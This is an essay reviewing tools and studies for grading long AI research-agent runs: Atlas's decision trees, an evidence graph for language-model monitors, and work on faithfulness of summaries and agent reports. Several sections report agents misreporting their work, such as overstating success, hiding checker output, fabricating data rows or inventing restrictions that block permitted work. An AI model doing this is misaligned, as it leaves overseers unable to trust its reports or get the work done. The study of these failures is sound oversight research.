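A timeline can show that an agent spent an afternoon running experiments, but not which other experiments it considered. To grade the agent's choice, a reviewer needs to know the alternatives and why the agent dropped them. A decision tree arranges the run around those choices. An evidence graph connects the agent's actions to the passages that record them, so a reader can trace a request to the actions and the reported result.

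### How Atlas draws a run as a tree

Atlas is a research workspace that Suh and colleagues built at the Allen Institute for AI. An AI agent works in it unattended, and the researcher returns to a tree with the research goal at its root. Each turn by the agent adds a node, and branches show the directions it pursued, deferred or ruled out. Ruled-out branches include a reason, and deferred ones remain open for later.

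Clicking a node opens a card that describes what the agent did, how the step was supposed to serve the goal, and which papers, hypotheses, experiments or findings came out of it. Findings also link back to the turns that produced them. Reviewers can also step through the turns in order without losing their place in the tree.

An appendix with the agent's prompts shows where the branches come from. The agent works in cycles of five phases: it explores a new angle, chooses what to focus on, analyses the material, runs experiments and reflects on the cycle. It must write a block headed "Decision", which starts with what it selected. Alternatives that are still possible go on lines marked "Deferred", each with a reason, and dead ends go on lines marked "Ruled out". When it analyses or experiments, the agent must also list the exact items it worked on. According to the analysis prompt, this list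 connects the analysis to its sources in the tree.

| Part of the tree | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| Order of the turns | The record of the run |
| Papers, code and results | The agent's tools |
| Link from an experiment to a hypothesis | The hypothesis the agent names when it starts the experiment |
| Link from an analysis to its sources | A list the agent writes |
| Deferred and ruled-out branches, with reasons | The agent's "Decision" block |

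The parts that make it a decision tree are therefore mostly the agent's own account. The prompts also influence the number of branches. They call for two or three deferred options in each of the choosing and reflecting phases, although the agent may omit them from the choosing phase if there is only one plausible path. Runs in the Atlas study averaged 15.9 turns, or about three cycles. At four to six deferred options per cycle, the prompts alone would account for 13 to 19 of the 22 in the average run. A large number of deferred branches is therefore weak evidence that the agent thought hard about its alternatives.

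Some of the instructions would be very useful to a grader. For example, an agent that chooses a hypothesis because it is easy to test must record any more central hypothesis it passed over.

But the agent can only record a choice if it recognises that it is making one. In the invented transcript about filtering training data, the decision to stop after two repeats might appear as a deferred branch, because the agent thought about running a third. The decision to carry on after the warning about skipped rows probably wouldn't appear at all. Suh and colleagues describe a similar case in an example of how someone might use Atlas. A researcher follows the links from a surprising finding back to its experiment, but he has to read the code to discover that the agent counted only exact matches as correct, which he considers too strict for open-ended questions.

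### The Atlas study

Suh and colleagues tested Atlas with 14 researchers, who each submitted two questions from their own work. The agent investigated each question once, producing 28 runs that averaged 84 minutes. Each participant reviewed one run in Atlas and the other in a baseline workspace with a chat panel and a file viewer. This baseline strengthens the design because it contained the complete transcript and all the outputs, including the agent's notes on the options it had deferred or ruled out. Participants could also ask the agent for summaries or diagrams.

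After a 20-minute introduction to each workspace, participants had 20 minutes for a six-part review task. In one part, they had to find a decision they would have made differently, or a path the agent had declined, and say whether the agent's reasoning was sound. They then rated the workspace.

| Median rating | Atlas | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Decision transparency (1 to 7) | 6.0 | 3.8 |
| Making sense of the outputs (1 to 7) | 6.0 | 4.0 |
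| Workload (0 to 20, lower is better) | 8.8 | 12.0 |

All three differences were statistically significant. Every participant preferred Atlas for understanding what the agent had decided and why, and 13 of the 14 reported a lower workload with it. The drop was mainly in mental demand, time pressure and frustration, even though the time limit was the same. Several participants said the abandoned options were hard to find in the baseline. Eight treated those options as a list of things to try next.

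Part of the difference in workload could be because the baseline runs happened to contain more material, with an average of 190 papers and other outputs, compared with 151 in the Atlas runs. Most of the extra items were papers, and the gap varied a lot between participants.

Participants generally found it easier to keep their place in Atlas than in the baseline. In a direct comparison, however, three preferred the baseline for staying oriented, because Atlas's added structure gave them more places to get lost. Two of the three attributed this to still learning the interface. All three had rated Atlas at least as high as the baseline for orientation right after using each, so their answers were not entirely consistent.

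The study measured reviewers' perceptions but, as Suh and colleagues acknowledge, not whether they judged the agent's decisions more accurately. The score for decision transparency combines agreement with three statements, including "I could tell why the agent made the choices it made." A participant who believed a false explanation in the tree would have agreed with that statement as readily as one who had read a true explanation. Another statement concerns directions the agent considered but did not pursue, which the tree displays.

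Participants also became more confident about what to do next, and this was the strongest effect in the study. Greater confidence helps a grader only if accuracy rises too. On questions such as whether the findings addressed the research goal, some participants found the two workspaces about equally useful, because in both they had to read the same final documents and judge for themselves.

Six participants then used Atlas for a total of one to six hours each over about a week. One said that the ruled-out paths were the most useful part, and another used the tree to correct a mistaken impression from a chat summary. But most stayed in the chat panel and didn't discover the other views of their material on their own. Two looked for the reasoning behind a branch and found only a record of what the agent had done. A tree may not help reviewers much unless someone shows them how to use it, and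 it may not contain the explanation they want.

It is also unclear whether the tree would work for much longer runs. The trees in the study had about 16 turns, whereas the orchestrator in the *Transect* case study produced 580 outputs. Suh and colleagues suggest that displays of such runs will need several levels of detail, and that several agents working together can reach an outcome without any single step being the decision.

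### A graph built by fixed rules

Another approach is to build the structure without asking the agent, or any other model, what the decisions were. Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, describe a program that does this, the Evidence-Grounded Behavior Graph. They designed it for monitors, which are language models that read an agent's work and point out decisions the user should check. The program follows fixed rules, so the same transcript always produces the same graph. It works in four steps:

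1. **Evidence.** The program cuts the transcript into units and gives each an identifier and a location. A paragraph of the agent's messages is one unit. A tool call and its result together form another.
2. **Behaviours.** It groups the units into behaviours, each with a demand (what the user asked for), actions (what the agent did) and a response (what the agent reported). To match them up, it uses identifiers and reply links already in the log.
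3. **Scopes.** It groups behaviours that belong to the same task into a scope.
4. **Relations.** It draws arrows between scopes. One kind of arrow shows that a task refers to an earlier one, and another shows which task came next. Each arrow keeps the evidence for the connection.

The monitor then reads the behaviours task by task, each with its original text and position in the run. The most recent task has the label "Current" and the others "History". The monitor, rather than the program, decides which choices matter.

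In a similar version for computer code, a behaviour consists of a condition, an operation and a result, such as "if the answer is blank, skip it, and return the average of the rest". Each function is a scope, and the arrows show which functions call or pass data to each other. The monitor chooses a file to read and gets the functions that match the task description and their immediate neighbours.

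In the invented transcript, this layout would group the instruction to repeat each test five times with the agent's two repeats, so a reviewer who opened that group would have both in front of them. The warning about skipped rows would be no easier to see, because the whole 1,900-line result belongs to a single unit.

These rules could also fit long research runs poorly. The program divides the work by user request, but a research agent may get one instruction and then work for six days. Most of the run could end up under one demand in one scope, leaving the graph with little structure. This remains a guess, because Sun and colleagues tested the transcript version on conversations in which users intervened repeatedly.

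### AgentMonBench

To find out whether the graph helps, Sun and colleagues created AgentMonBench, a set of three tests with 100 examples each. All three come from software engineering:

- **SpecGAP** removes a few requirements, usually four or five, from the description of a software project. The code still follows them, and the monitor has to find the rules that the description no longer mentions. A missing rule might say how to score unanswered questions, which could change the ranking of the models being compared.
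- **SilentSwap** leaves the description alone and makes five changes to the code that the project's existing tests don't catch. The monitor has to find them. In one example, the code is supposed to accept only exact answers but now accepts similar ones.
- **FeedbackTrace** uses real sessions between users and coding agents. Each transcript stops just before the user objects to something the agent did. The monitor has to identify that decision and cite the passages that show it.

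Sun and colleagues tested eight language models as monitors, comparing their performance with the graph and with the original material. The table gives scores from 0 to 1 for five of the models, with the score for the original material first. For the two code tests, the score measures how well the monitor located the relevant code. The last two columns are for FeedbackTrace. "Right decision" is the average of two model judges' scores for how well the monitor described the decision. "Right evidence" is the share of sessions in which the monitor cited at least one reference passage.

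| Monitor | SpecGAP | SilentSwap | Right decision | Right evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.37 → 0.41 | 0.29 → 0.43 | 0.378 → 0.480 | 0.48 → 0.60 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.31 → 0.46 | 0.42 → 0.62 | 0.513 → 0.508 | 0.54 → 0.58 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.50 → 0.57 | 0.46 → 0.67 | 0.480 → 0.493 | 0.55 → 0.61 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.50 → 0.60 | 0.56 → 0.68 | 0.420 → 0.505 | 0.55 → 0.61 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.17 → 0.36 | 0.29 → 0.41 | 0.258 → 0.280 | 0.34 → 0.37 |

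The graph helped all eight models locate code in both code tests. The gains on real user sessions were smaller and less consistent. GPT-5.6 Terra did very slightly worse at describing the decision, and its score for whether the cited passages proved the point fell from 0.588 to 0.565. With 100 sessions, a gain of three or four percentage points in the last column could easily be chance for any one model, although all eight improved in that column.

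Finding the evidence also didn't guarantee that a monitor could explain it. On SilentSwap, GPT-5.6 Sol became much better at locating the changed lines, but its score for explaining what had changed stayed at 0.598.

Averaged over three of the models, monitors reading the original sessions cited the right evidence in 67% of the shortest third of sessions and 42% of the longest third. With the graph, that last figure was about 11 percentage points higher. The typical session in the longest third was still only about 86,000 tokens, or roughly four and a half hours of reading at the pace assumed earlier. The run in *Transect* was about 150 times longer.

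Sun and colleagues also built the graph into a review system for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and tried it on five research tasks. With the system, Codex disclosed problems that it had otherwise left unmentioned. In one case, examples derived from the validation data had entered the training data and raised the score. In another, the new method and the baseline had received different search budgets. A grader of research needs to catch decisions like these. But the system also gave Codex explicit review criteria and told it when to review, so the five cases can't show how much the graph contributed.

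For human reviewers, these results suggest that a monitor with a graph could help choose which passages to read first, but not that reviewers could skip the rest. The best monitors cited the right evidence in 61% of sessions, so a reviewer who relied on their citations would often look in the wrong place. The monitors were also told that every session contained exactly one decision to find. Reviewers of real runs have no such guarantee, and these scores don't measure how many false alarms a monitor would raise if there were nothing to find.

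The results provide even less evidence about whether people should read the graph themselves, because no human reviewers took part as readers. A layout that helps a model cite the right identifier might be tedious for a person, or it might help a person more, since people find it harder than models do to remember an instruction from hours earlier. FeedbackTrace also contains only decisions that a user noticed and objected to, so it can't test for bad decisions that looked fine.

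### Two conversations side by side

*AgentStepper* (Hutter and Pradel, 2026), a debugger for coding agents, changes the layout less radically. It keeps events in order but splits them into two columns that look like chats. One column contains the messages between the agent's program and the language model, and the other contains the program's tool calls and their results. A model condenses each message to one sentence and is instructed to focus on what differs from the previous message. Clicking the sentence opens the full text. A third panel shows what changed in the code after each tool call.

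Developers can also pause a live run and edit a prompt or a tool result to see what happens. Someone grading a finished run would only need the display.

The user study had 12 participants, half of them computer science students and half doctoral candidates. Six used AgentStepper, and the other six read the raw logs in an ordinary code editor. Both groups had 25 minutes to answer 14 questions about one run, then 12 minutes to find the bug behind each of two failed runs.

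| | AgentStepper | Raw logs |
|---|---|---|
| Median score on the questions | 67% | 64% |
| Bugs found | 6 of 10 attempts | 2 of 12 attempts |
| Average frustration (out of 7) | 2.4 | 5.4 |

Hutter and Pradel left out one AgentStepper user's attempts at the bugs because that person already knew the agents. They describe the difference in success rates as statistically significant for both bugs, but the numbers don't seem to support this. For each bug, 3 of 5 AgentStepper users succeeded, compared with 1 of 6 in the other group. If the tool made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least that large in its favour about 20% of the time. Combining the results for the two bugs lowers this to about 5%, but that calculation treats two attempts by the same person as independent.

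The study still shows why measuring comfort isn't enough. Participants who used AgentStepper were much less frustrated, but their answers to the 14 questions were hardly better. Reviewers in the Atlas study could likewise have felt much better about their work even if its quality barely improved.

A good display can also reveal errors that a tool's messages don't. In one of the bugs, the agent tried to edit a file and the tool reported success, but the file hadn't changed. AgentStepper had recorded the actual state of the code after each step, so the missing change was visible. In the invented transcript, a record of which data the sub-agent actually used, shown next to its report, might expose the fifty made-up rows.

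The three tools differ most in who decides what counts as important:

| | Atlas | Evidence-Grounded Behavior Graph | AgentStepper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arranged by | Options chosen or set aside | Task and supporting evidence | Order of events |
| Main source of the structure | The agent's account | Fixed rules | Order of messages and tool calls |
| Abandoned options | Separate branches | Only in the original text | Only in the messages, possibly missing from their summaries |
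| Readers tested | 14 researchers | 8 language models | 12 students and doctoral candidates |
| Measured | Ratings | Decisions and evidence found | Answers, bugs found and ratings |

*Graphectory Viewer* (2026) displays agent runs as graphs. Its five-person trial, like the AgentGUI quiz, tested only whether people could find things. One task was to find a run in which the agent repeated a command at least 20 times.

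### When there was no clear decision

Research is often less orderly than a decision tree, which shows it as a series of choices, each with named options and a reason for the one taken. An agent might drift towards a method because its first script happened to run, and each later step makes switching harder. If the agent is then prompted for a decision and two or three alternatives, it can supply them even if it never considered those alternatives during the work.

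This is the main objection to decision trees, and it can affect grades. A reviewer might reward the agent for careful thought that never took place, or overlook the drift because the most important choice in the run has no branch. Suh and colleagues see a related danger in AI-generated views, which people can't check if they can't tell how the views were made. One participant in their week-long trial had this problem with a display that grouped papers, because the basis for the groups was unclear.

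Designers can reduce the problem by linking every node to its source and publishing the rules that created it. The Evidence-Grounded Behavior Graph does both. *AgentTrails* (2026) also builds its graphs from the recorded steps of a run, and its chat assistant helps people interpret the graph but doesn't determine its contents. With tools like these, a reviewer who doubts a connection can look up the passages behind it.

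Experts can also check a graph against the run. *Graph of Trace* (2026) describes a system that draws a research agent's steps while the agent works. In one case, all 23 steps and 30 of the 32 links were accurate. Such a check seems to cover only what the graph shows, so a missing step might not affect the accuracy score. The same graph scored only 2 for interpretability, against an average of 4.43 across all cases, so an accurate graph isn't necessarily easy to understand.

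Source links and visible rules only partly solve the problem. A link to the agent's "Decision" block proves that the agent wrote the block, but not that it considered the alternatives when it made the choice. Earlier work on an alternative, such as a search, a calculation or a small trial, would be better evidence. Fixed rules avoid relying on the agent's account, but they miss decisions that nobody wrote down. The choice of rules can also affect the result. *AgentTrails* combines the graphs of several runs, and the paper notes that there are many ways to do this, such as matching steps that use the same data or steps that serve the same purpose. Each could produce a different picture of the same work.

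The plain transcript has its own bias, though, because it makes abandoned options easy to miss. They are easier to find in a tree. But a missing branch doesn't mean the agent had no other choice, so a reviewer still has to look for unrecorded decisions in the code, settings and tool results.

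## What summaries of a run leave out or change

Timelines and trees help reviewers find important passages faster, but most reviewers will also read summaries, and some will read little else. In the invented transcript about filtering training data, the sub-agent's report, the compaction and the final paper all give the same unsupported result for the second dataset.

### Four summaries of one run

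| Summary | Who writes it | From what | Can the reviewer see the original? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's own report | The agent | Whatever its context still holds at the end | Yes, if someone saved the transcript |
| Compaction | Usually the agent | Its working context up to that point | Usually, in the full log |
| Reasoning summary | Often a second model at the provider | The agent's hidden reasoning | No |
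| Summary for the reviewer | A model or a person | The transcript, or parts of it | Yes |

After several compactions, an agent's context may consist mostly of earlier summaries and recent work. Unless it rereads its files, it may then write its final report with little more information about the first day than a reviewer who has read only the summaries. A sub-agent's report to the orchestrator and a chat reply to a researcher who returns and asks what happened are also agents' own reports.

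An agent writes a compaction so that it can continue working, and this purpose affects what it keeps. *CompactionRL* (2026), a paper on training agents that work across compactions, includes instructions for a model that scores these summaries. The model gives up to five points for faithfulness and up to five for usefulness to the agent that continues the work. The summary should preserve requirements, the current state, failures, obstacles and next steps. Someone grading the run may also want to know why the agent dropped an idea on the first day, but the agent can continue without that information, so a summary could omit it and still get full marks.

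Zhuang, Xing and Zhang (*AgentClick*, 2026) claim that compactions often omit content that users need, though they don't measure how often. Their software lets the user edit a compaction before the agent saves it, but this can't help someone who grades the run after it has finished.

Summaries for the reviewer include the short descriptions on Transect's phase cards. Their big advantage is that the reviewer can check them against the transcript.

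### The reasoning a reviewer can't read

In the invented transcript, entry 212 contains the agent's reasoning about stopping after two repeats. With many commercial models, a reviewer would never see the original text of that reasoning. According to Anthropic's current documentation, users see a summary of the model's step-by-step reasoning or, by default on many models, an empty field, but "never the raw chain of thought".

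A 2025 version of Anthropic's *extended thinking* documentation says that a different model writes the summary and that the reasoning model doesn't receive the summary. AWS's *Extended thinking*, which covers the same Claude models on Amazon's cloud service, warns that the summariser's instructions may change. If one agent seems more open about its doubts than another that ran months earlier, the difference could come from the summariser.

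OpenAI similarly shows users reasoning only in summarised form, according to its guide *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API*, which was written for the older models o3 and o4-mini. JD42 reported in *'concise' reasoning summary returns null since March 27*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, that one of the summary settings had stopped returning any text. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models do provide raw reasoning, but the company's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* notes that its hosted models don't.

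Real logs can contain very little reasoning. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, analysed 5,851 sessions in which developers worked with coding agents. Only 670 sessions (11.5%) included any recorded reasoning, and the median reasoning entry was 40 characters long, or about seven words.

If a summarised log gives no reason for a choice, the agent may still have had one, and any reason it does give may not be in the agent's words. In "Two are probably enough", the word "probably" could express the agent's own doubt or the summariser's caution. Even the raw text would not settle why the agent made the choice, because a model's stated reasoning need not reflect how it reached its answer, according to research cited in *Beyond fabrication* (2026). A grade is more reliable when it is based on what the agent did, which in this case was to run two repeats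 when the instructions required five.

### Five kinds of error

Faithfulness is the degree to which the record supports each statement in a summary. The table shows five ways a summary of the invented run could mislead a reviewer.

| Error | In the summary | In the record |
|---|---|---|
| Unsupported statement: the record contradicts it or doesn't establish it | "The filter brings no gain on the second dataset." | The sub-agent tested fifty rows it had written itself. |
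| Omission: something the reader needs is missing | No mention of skipped data | The script skipped 31% of the test rows. |
| Lost qualification: a claim becomes broader or more certain | "Two repeats are enough." | "Two are probably enough." |
| Altered order: events appear in a different sequence | "The agent chose to run two repeats, and both showed no gain." | The agent saw both results and then chose to stop. |
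| Invented reason: the explanation isn't in the record | "It stopped to save money." | It didn't want to wait forty minutes. |

A summary that changes the order of events can change a run's grade. An agent that decides in advance to run two repeats has a weak plan, but one that stops because the first two results agree has made the amount of evidence depend on the results, which makes it easier to mistake chance for a finding.

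A summary can be completely faithful and still omit nearly everything. For example, "The agent ran some experiments and wrote a paper" is true of the invented run but doesn't help a reviewer grade it.

*RIDAR* (2026) describes a system for catching integrity problems in research agents' work, and includes a checklist that also suits summaries. Reviewers can use it to check whether the record supports words such as "all", "verified" and "significant", and whether an experiment isolated the cause given in each causal explanation. They can also check whether the final text reports the agent's doubts and unfavourable results, including those from unfinished runs.

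### A true statement that can't support a grade

In the shadow evaluations, Kirgis and colleagues give a timeline of the TabPFN run. According to one entry, the agent "retires each of its initial hypotheses" after a series of failed experiments and decides to write up a negative result. The entry is accurate, and it sounds like good research, since scientists are supposed to give up ideas that fail.

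The decision looks much worse in the text of the same paper, which describes how the agents quickly rejected reasonable hypotheses using small datasets and methods too weak to detect a real effect reliably. The TabPFN agent created artificial shifts in real datasets and tried data with real-world shifts only in its final experiments. It then argued that no detector of the kind it had been asked for could exist. Viet Nguyen, who graded the paper, called the step from a few failed signals to that conclusion "a huge leap".

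Suppose, using invented numbers, that a hypothesis has a 50% chance of being right and that a wrong hypothesis passes the test 5% of the time.

| Chance that the test detects a real effect | Chance that the hypothesis is right after failing the test |
|---|---|
| 90% | 10% |
| 50% | 34% |
| 30% | 42% |

In the first row, giving up the hypothesis is sensible. In the last row, the failed test has barely changed the odds, and an agent with days left should probably run a bigger test. The timeline entry fits all three rows equally well.

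To grade the decision, a reviewer would need to know how large the tests were, how big an effect would have mattered, and what a better test would have required. "Underpowered" is itself the analysts' summary of such details, and although it identifies the right problem, the reviewer should still look up the numbers.

### Losing a fact at each level

When a transcript is too long for a model to read at once, software can summarise it in pieces and then summarise the summaries. Each step can remove information that the next step cannot restore.

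| Level | Text | What it loses |
|---|---|---|
| Log | Two repeats on the first dataset, of the five required, show no gain. The script skipped 31% of the test rows. | |
| Summary of the hour | Two of the five repeats on the first dataset show no gain. The script skipped some test rows. | How many rows it skipped |
| Summary of the day | Two repeats on the first dataset show no gain. | The skipped rows and the three missing repeats |
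| Summary of the run | The filter brings no gain on the first dataset. | The number of repeats |

Each line is a reasonable summary of the one above it. A reviewer who followed a link from the run summary to the day summary would find that the two agree and might stop checking, so the links need to lead all the way back to the log.

*Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a system of this kind. A model first cut each agent run from about 50,000 tokens to about 10,000. It then condensed each group of 36 summaries into about 10,000 tokens, an average of 280 tokens, or roughly 200 words, per run. The researchers wanted to see how behaviour changed over training. Losing individual decisions may not matter much for that purpose, but it would matter to a grader. At the same overall ratio of 180 to 1, the 13-million-token run in *Transect*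 would shrink to about 72,000 tokens, or four hours of reading.

### What agents' reports get wrong

During the week-long trial of Atlas, one participant concluded from a chat summary that an experiment had run successfully, but the trajectory showed that the agent had failed to retrieve the intended dataset. Suh and colleagues don't quote the summary, so it isn't clear whether the summary contained a false statement or just left out the failure. Either way, someone who relied on it would have accepted evidence from a test that never took place.

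Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, measured how often reports contain such errors. They compared the claims in 435 reports, each from a separate coding session, with the conversation and tool records that preceded each report. One researcher labelled the claims and another verified the labels. They counted a claim as unfaithful if the records contradicted it or if it went beyond what the records established. They found at least one unfaithful claim in 162 reports (37%) and three or more in 57.

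To find out what kinds of errors agents make, the study used a separate set of 339 claims that users had challenged and the agents had then admitted were wrong or unsupported.

| Category | Share of claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Overstated success | 69.3% | The agent passed 225 tests and reported "Done", but had pushed the work to the wrong place. |
| Misreported observations | 13.3% | The agent filtered a code checker's output so that only one summary line was left, then reported "All clean". |
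| Faulty technical explanations | 12.4% | The agent blamed one audio component for a silent player without isolating the cause. |
| Misattributed evidence | 8.3% | The agent reported a new version as "deployed and healthy", but the health check was for the old one. |

Some claims fit two categories, so the shares add up to more than 100%. These are also only the errors users noticed, so believable ones are probably underrepresented. Many of the false claims accompanied real work. The 225 tests did pass, so a reviewer who checked only the tests would have found nothing wrong.

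The evidence on research agents is mixed. *Beyond fabrication* cites MLR-Bench, a 2025 study that found invented or invalid experimental results in about 80% of the cases it inspected. Kirgis and colleagues, by contrast, found no sign that their agents had hidden or misrepresented experiments to make a result more convincing. Their agents ran on a newer model, and the orchestrators were instructed to double-check the sub-agents' work. Those instructions may matter, since Anthropic acknowledges that Claude Opus 5 "can relay claims from subagents to users without verifying them" (quoted in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, 2026).

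An accurate report can still mislead through what it emphasises. The two agents in the shadow evaluations sent their drafts to several AI reviewing tools. The most lenient tool recommended accepting early drafts, while the others were far more critical. Both agents cited the lenient recommendation as important context in their final reports. The recommendation was real, so a reader who checked the claim against the record would confirm it. However, at the original deadline the agents had disclosed that their own reviewer rated the papers a "Weak Reject", which makes deliberate concealment seem unlikely.

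### What they leave out

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also measured how much of a session the agent's final message covers. They matched the claims in 5,115 of these messages to the logged actions and found that a message referred to 9.4% of the actions on average.

That figure mostly reflects how short the reports are. The median session had 59 actions, the median report had four claims, and the method matched each claim to at most one action. A report with four claims could therefore cover no more than 7% of 59 actions, however well the agent chose what to mention. The measure also gives every action equal weight, whether it is a failed experiment or the opening of a file, so it can't show how many consequential decisions the reports omitted.

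Low coverage in a report is not a warning sign for reviewers. In sessions where developers later changed or removed the agent's code, the reports covered only about 1.6 percentage points less of the work than in other sessions.

The study also found that reports can make the work look closer to the plan than it was. For 2,327 sessions, the researchers compared the sequences of actions the agent planned, took and reported. When the agent followed its plan, the report tended to match the log. The further the agent departed from the plan, the more the report resembled the plan rather than the log (correlation 0.55). Controlling for the lengths of the three sequences hardly changed this correlation.

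The comparison uses only six types of action, such as reading, writing and running commands, so it can't show that an agent reported a specific step it never took. But if research agents do the same, their reports will be least reliable about changes of plan, which are often the decisions a reviewer most needs to grade.

### When a summary becomes an instruction

Mistakes in a compaction can change the run itself, because the agent acts on them. *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?* (2026) studies compactions that state permissions or requirements the record contradicts. In one example, someone rejects a request, and the agent summarizes the rejection as a general rule that it needs approval.

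On new test cases, two AI readers confirmed an invented restriction in 1.2–2.4% of the summaries and an invented permission in 0.1–1.3%. The true rates may be higher, because the readers saw only summaries that a rule-based filter had flagged. If each compaction has a 2% chance of adding a false rule, independently of the others, a run with 20 compactions has a 33% chance of picking up at least one false rule.

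The paper also cites more serious cases. OpenAI described an agent in training that followed restrictions it had invented before a compaction. A second report describes summaries that included instructions to hide failures and make up missing data.

A false rule can also lead to an unfair grade. Suppose an agent decides against using a helpful dataset because "downloads need approval". A reviewer might praise its caution or blame the user for a bad rule. Searching for the first mention of the rule would show whether it came from the user or from one of the agent's summaries.

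### Checking a report with another model

A reviewer could ask a language model to compare a report with the log, but the results depend heavily on how the model does it. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich used a model to judge whether the log supported each claim that simple matching rules couldn't classify, and checked 99 of its judgements by hand. Of the 63 claims that the human coder considered unsupported, the model had labelled 37 as supported. The model's estimate that 35.3% of all claims lacked support was therefore probably too low, and the researchers drew no conclusions from it.

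Yang and colleagues had more success with FaithDetector, a checker based on GPT-6 Astra. It lists the claims in a report and compares each with the record, using the error categories above as a guide. They also gave the same model the same material and just asked whether it found any unfaithful claims.

| | FaithDetector | Simple question |
|---|---|---|
| Unfaithful claims found | 87.0% | 59.7% |
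| Flags that were correct | 90.9% | 78.8% |

The test covered 2,356 claims. The scores imply that about 480 were unfaithful and that FaithDetector missed about 60 of those, compared with about 195 for the simple question.

The same team defined the error categories and labelled the test claims, which may have helped FaithDetector. Some of its false alarms were also debatable. One report included the claim that an installation command had created a file. The researchers accepted this because the command normally creates that file, but FaithDetector flagged it as unverified. Claims about research could be harder to judge than claims about code, because a log can show that a test failed but not whether the idea deserved another try.

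Checkers like these also start from a report's claims. In the invented run, a checker could look up the sub-agent's record and flag the claim about the second dataset. But if the report never mentioned how many test rows the script used, the checker would have no statement to compare with the warning about skipped rows.

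## How summaries affect a reviewer's verdict

An error in a summary does no harm if the reviewer notices it or would have given the same grade anyway. To find out how often summaries change grades, researchers would have to give some reviewers a full agent transcript and others only a summary of the same run. There doesn't seem to be a published trial like this, but studies of short agent runs, patient records, product reviews and medical videos each test part of the question.

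### Short agent runs

In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) tested how well people check the work of an agent that uses a web browser. In one study, 12 employees of a large technology company judged whether the agent's answers on finished tasks were right. They saw each run in one of three condensed forms, which the researchers had prepared by hand, and could open the full record at any time.

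| Condensed form | Wrong answers judged correctly | Right answers judged correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Flowchart of the agent's steps | 9 of 23 | 11 of 12 |
| Short justification with links to screenshots | 12 of 23 | 10 of 12 |
| Checklist of requirements, plus the agent's assumptions | 15 of 23 | 12 of 12 |

Each form came with its own tasks, so some of the difference may be due to the tasks. The participants' explanations are more informative. When they accepted a wrong answer, they often said that the agent's process looked reasonable, and the flowchart showed little besides the process. A summary of a research run could reassure a grader in the same way. In the invented transcript, one of the two datasets was fifty made-up rows, but the summary "Tested the filter on two datasets, found no gain and wrote the paper" would still make the process look reasonable.

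People also missed errors when they had the ordinary, detailed display. In an earlier study, participants asked the agent whether annual passes to an aquarium would be cheaper than daily tickets. In six attempts, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it, and only three participants noticed. The tasks were also short, and people typically checked them in under ten minutes, so a summary couldn't save much reading.

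### Patient records and product reviews

Hospital doctors have a reading problem more like a transcript reviewer's, because one patient's record can contain thousands of notes. In *Verifiable Summarization of Electronic Health Records Using Large Language Models* (2025), Verma, Alsentzer and colleagues asked eight doctors to answer 19 questions about the heart-failure history of each of eight patients. The doctors had only the record for some patients, and for others they also had a language model's summary with references to the original notes.

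The doctors answered 86.7% of questions correctly with the summary and 88.1% without it. They took 9.5 minutes per patient with it and 10.3 without it. Neither difference was statistically significant, although a rough calculation from the reported variation can't rule out a loss of about five percentage points in accuracy. When they had a summary, they relied on it alone for 69.5% of questions.

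This is encouraging for looking up facts, but the summaries followed a template of facts that matter in heart failure, so they were likely to contain the answers to the questionnaire. Questions about a patient's weight or past procedures also have definite answers, unlike the question of whether an agent gave up an idea too soon.

Summaries had a much larger effect in *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (Alessa, Somane and colleagues, 2025), a study of product reviews. According to UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?*, 70 people read either original reviews or summaries by a language model. Those who read the summaries said they would buy the product in 84% of cases, compared with 52% for the original reviews. The paper reports this as "32% more likely", but the gap is 32 percentage points, a relative increase of 62%.

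The researchers had deliberately chosen reviews whose tone changed drastically in the summary, for example from negative to positive. The result shows that a distorted summary can change a decision, but not how much an average summary would. About 26% of all the summaries they tested changed the tone of the original. Most of the models were small, and newer ones may do better.

*When Generative Artificial Intelligence Meets Human Reviews* (Wang, Tong and Dong, 2025) reports a field experiment on the travel site Trip.com. AI summaries of hotel reviews increased purchases, and customers spent less effort on detailed reviews and looked at more hotels instead. The increase in purchases doesn't show whether customers chose better hotels. If graders behave the same way, they might use the time they save to grade more runs rather than read the important passages more carefully.

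### A condensed video that kept almost everything

Capsule endoscopy is the best example of a condensed record that saves time without losing findings. In *AI-assisted capsule endoscopy reading in suspected small bowel bleeding*, Spada, Piccirelli and colleagues (2024) compared two ways of reading videos from 133 patients. An expert at the patient's hospital watched the full video. An expert at another hospital then watched a short version containing only the images in which software suspected an abnormality. A board of experts reviewed all the videos and settled disagreements. The table covers lesions with moderate or high potential for bleeding.

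| | Full video | Condensed video |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of images | 28,810 | 1,199 |
| Average reading time for the small bowel | 33.7 minutes | 3.8 minutes |
| Lesions found (of 364) | 236 | 320 |
| Patients with at least one lesion found (of 105) | 83 | 98 |

The condensed videos contained 362 of the 364 lesions. Their readers missed 44 lesions, 42 of which were on screen. Nearly all the misses therefore came from readers overlooking lesions they were shown, even though they watched the short videos at less than half the usual speed and the software drew a box around each suspected lesion.

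The improvement was mainly in less serious lesions, some of which doctors now consider irrelevant. For lesions with high bleeding potential, the experts found 108 of 123 with the condensed video and 98 with the full one, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. The system's maker supplied equipment for the study, and several of the researchers had received fees or travel support from the company.

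The total of 364 is probably too low, because it counts only lesions found in at least one of the two readings. If the readings missed lesions independently, about 30 more would have been missed in both. The true figure could be higher still, since a lesion that is hard to see in one version is likely to be hard to see in the other.

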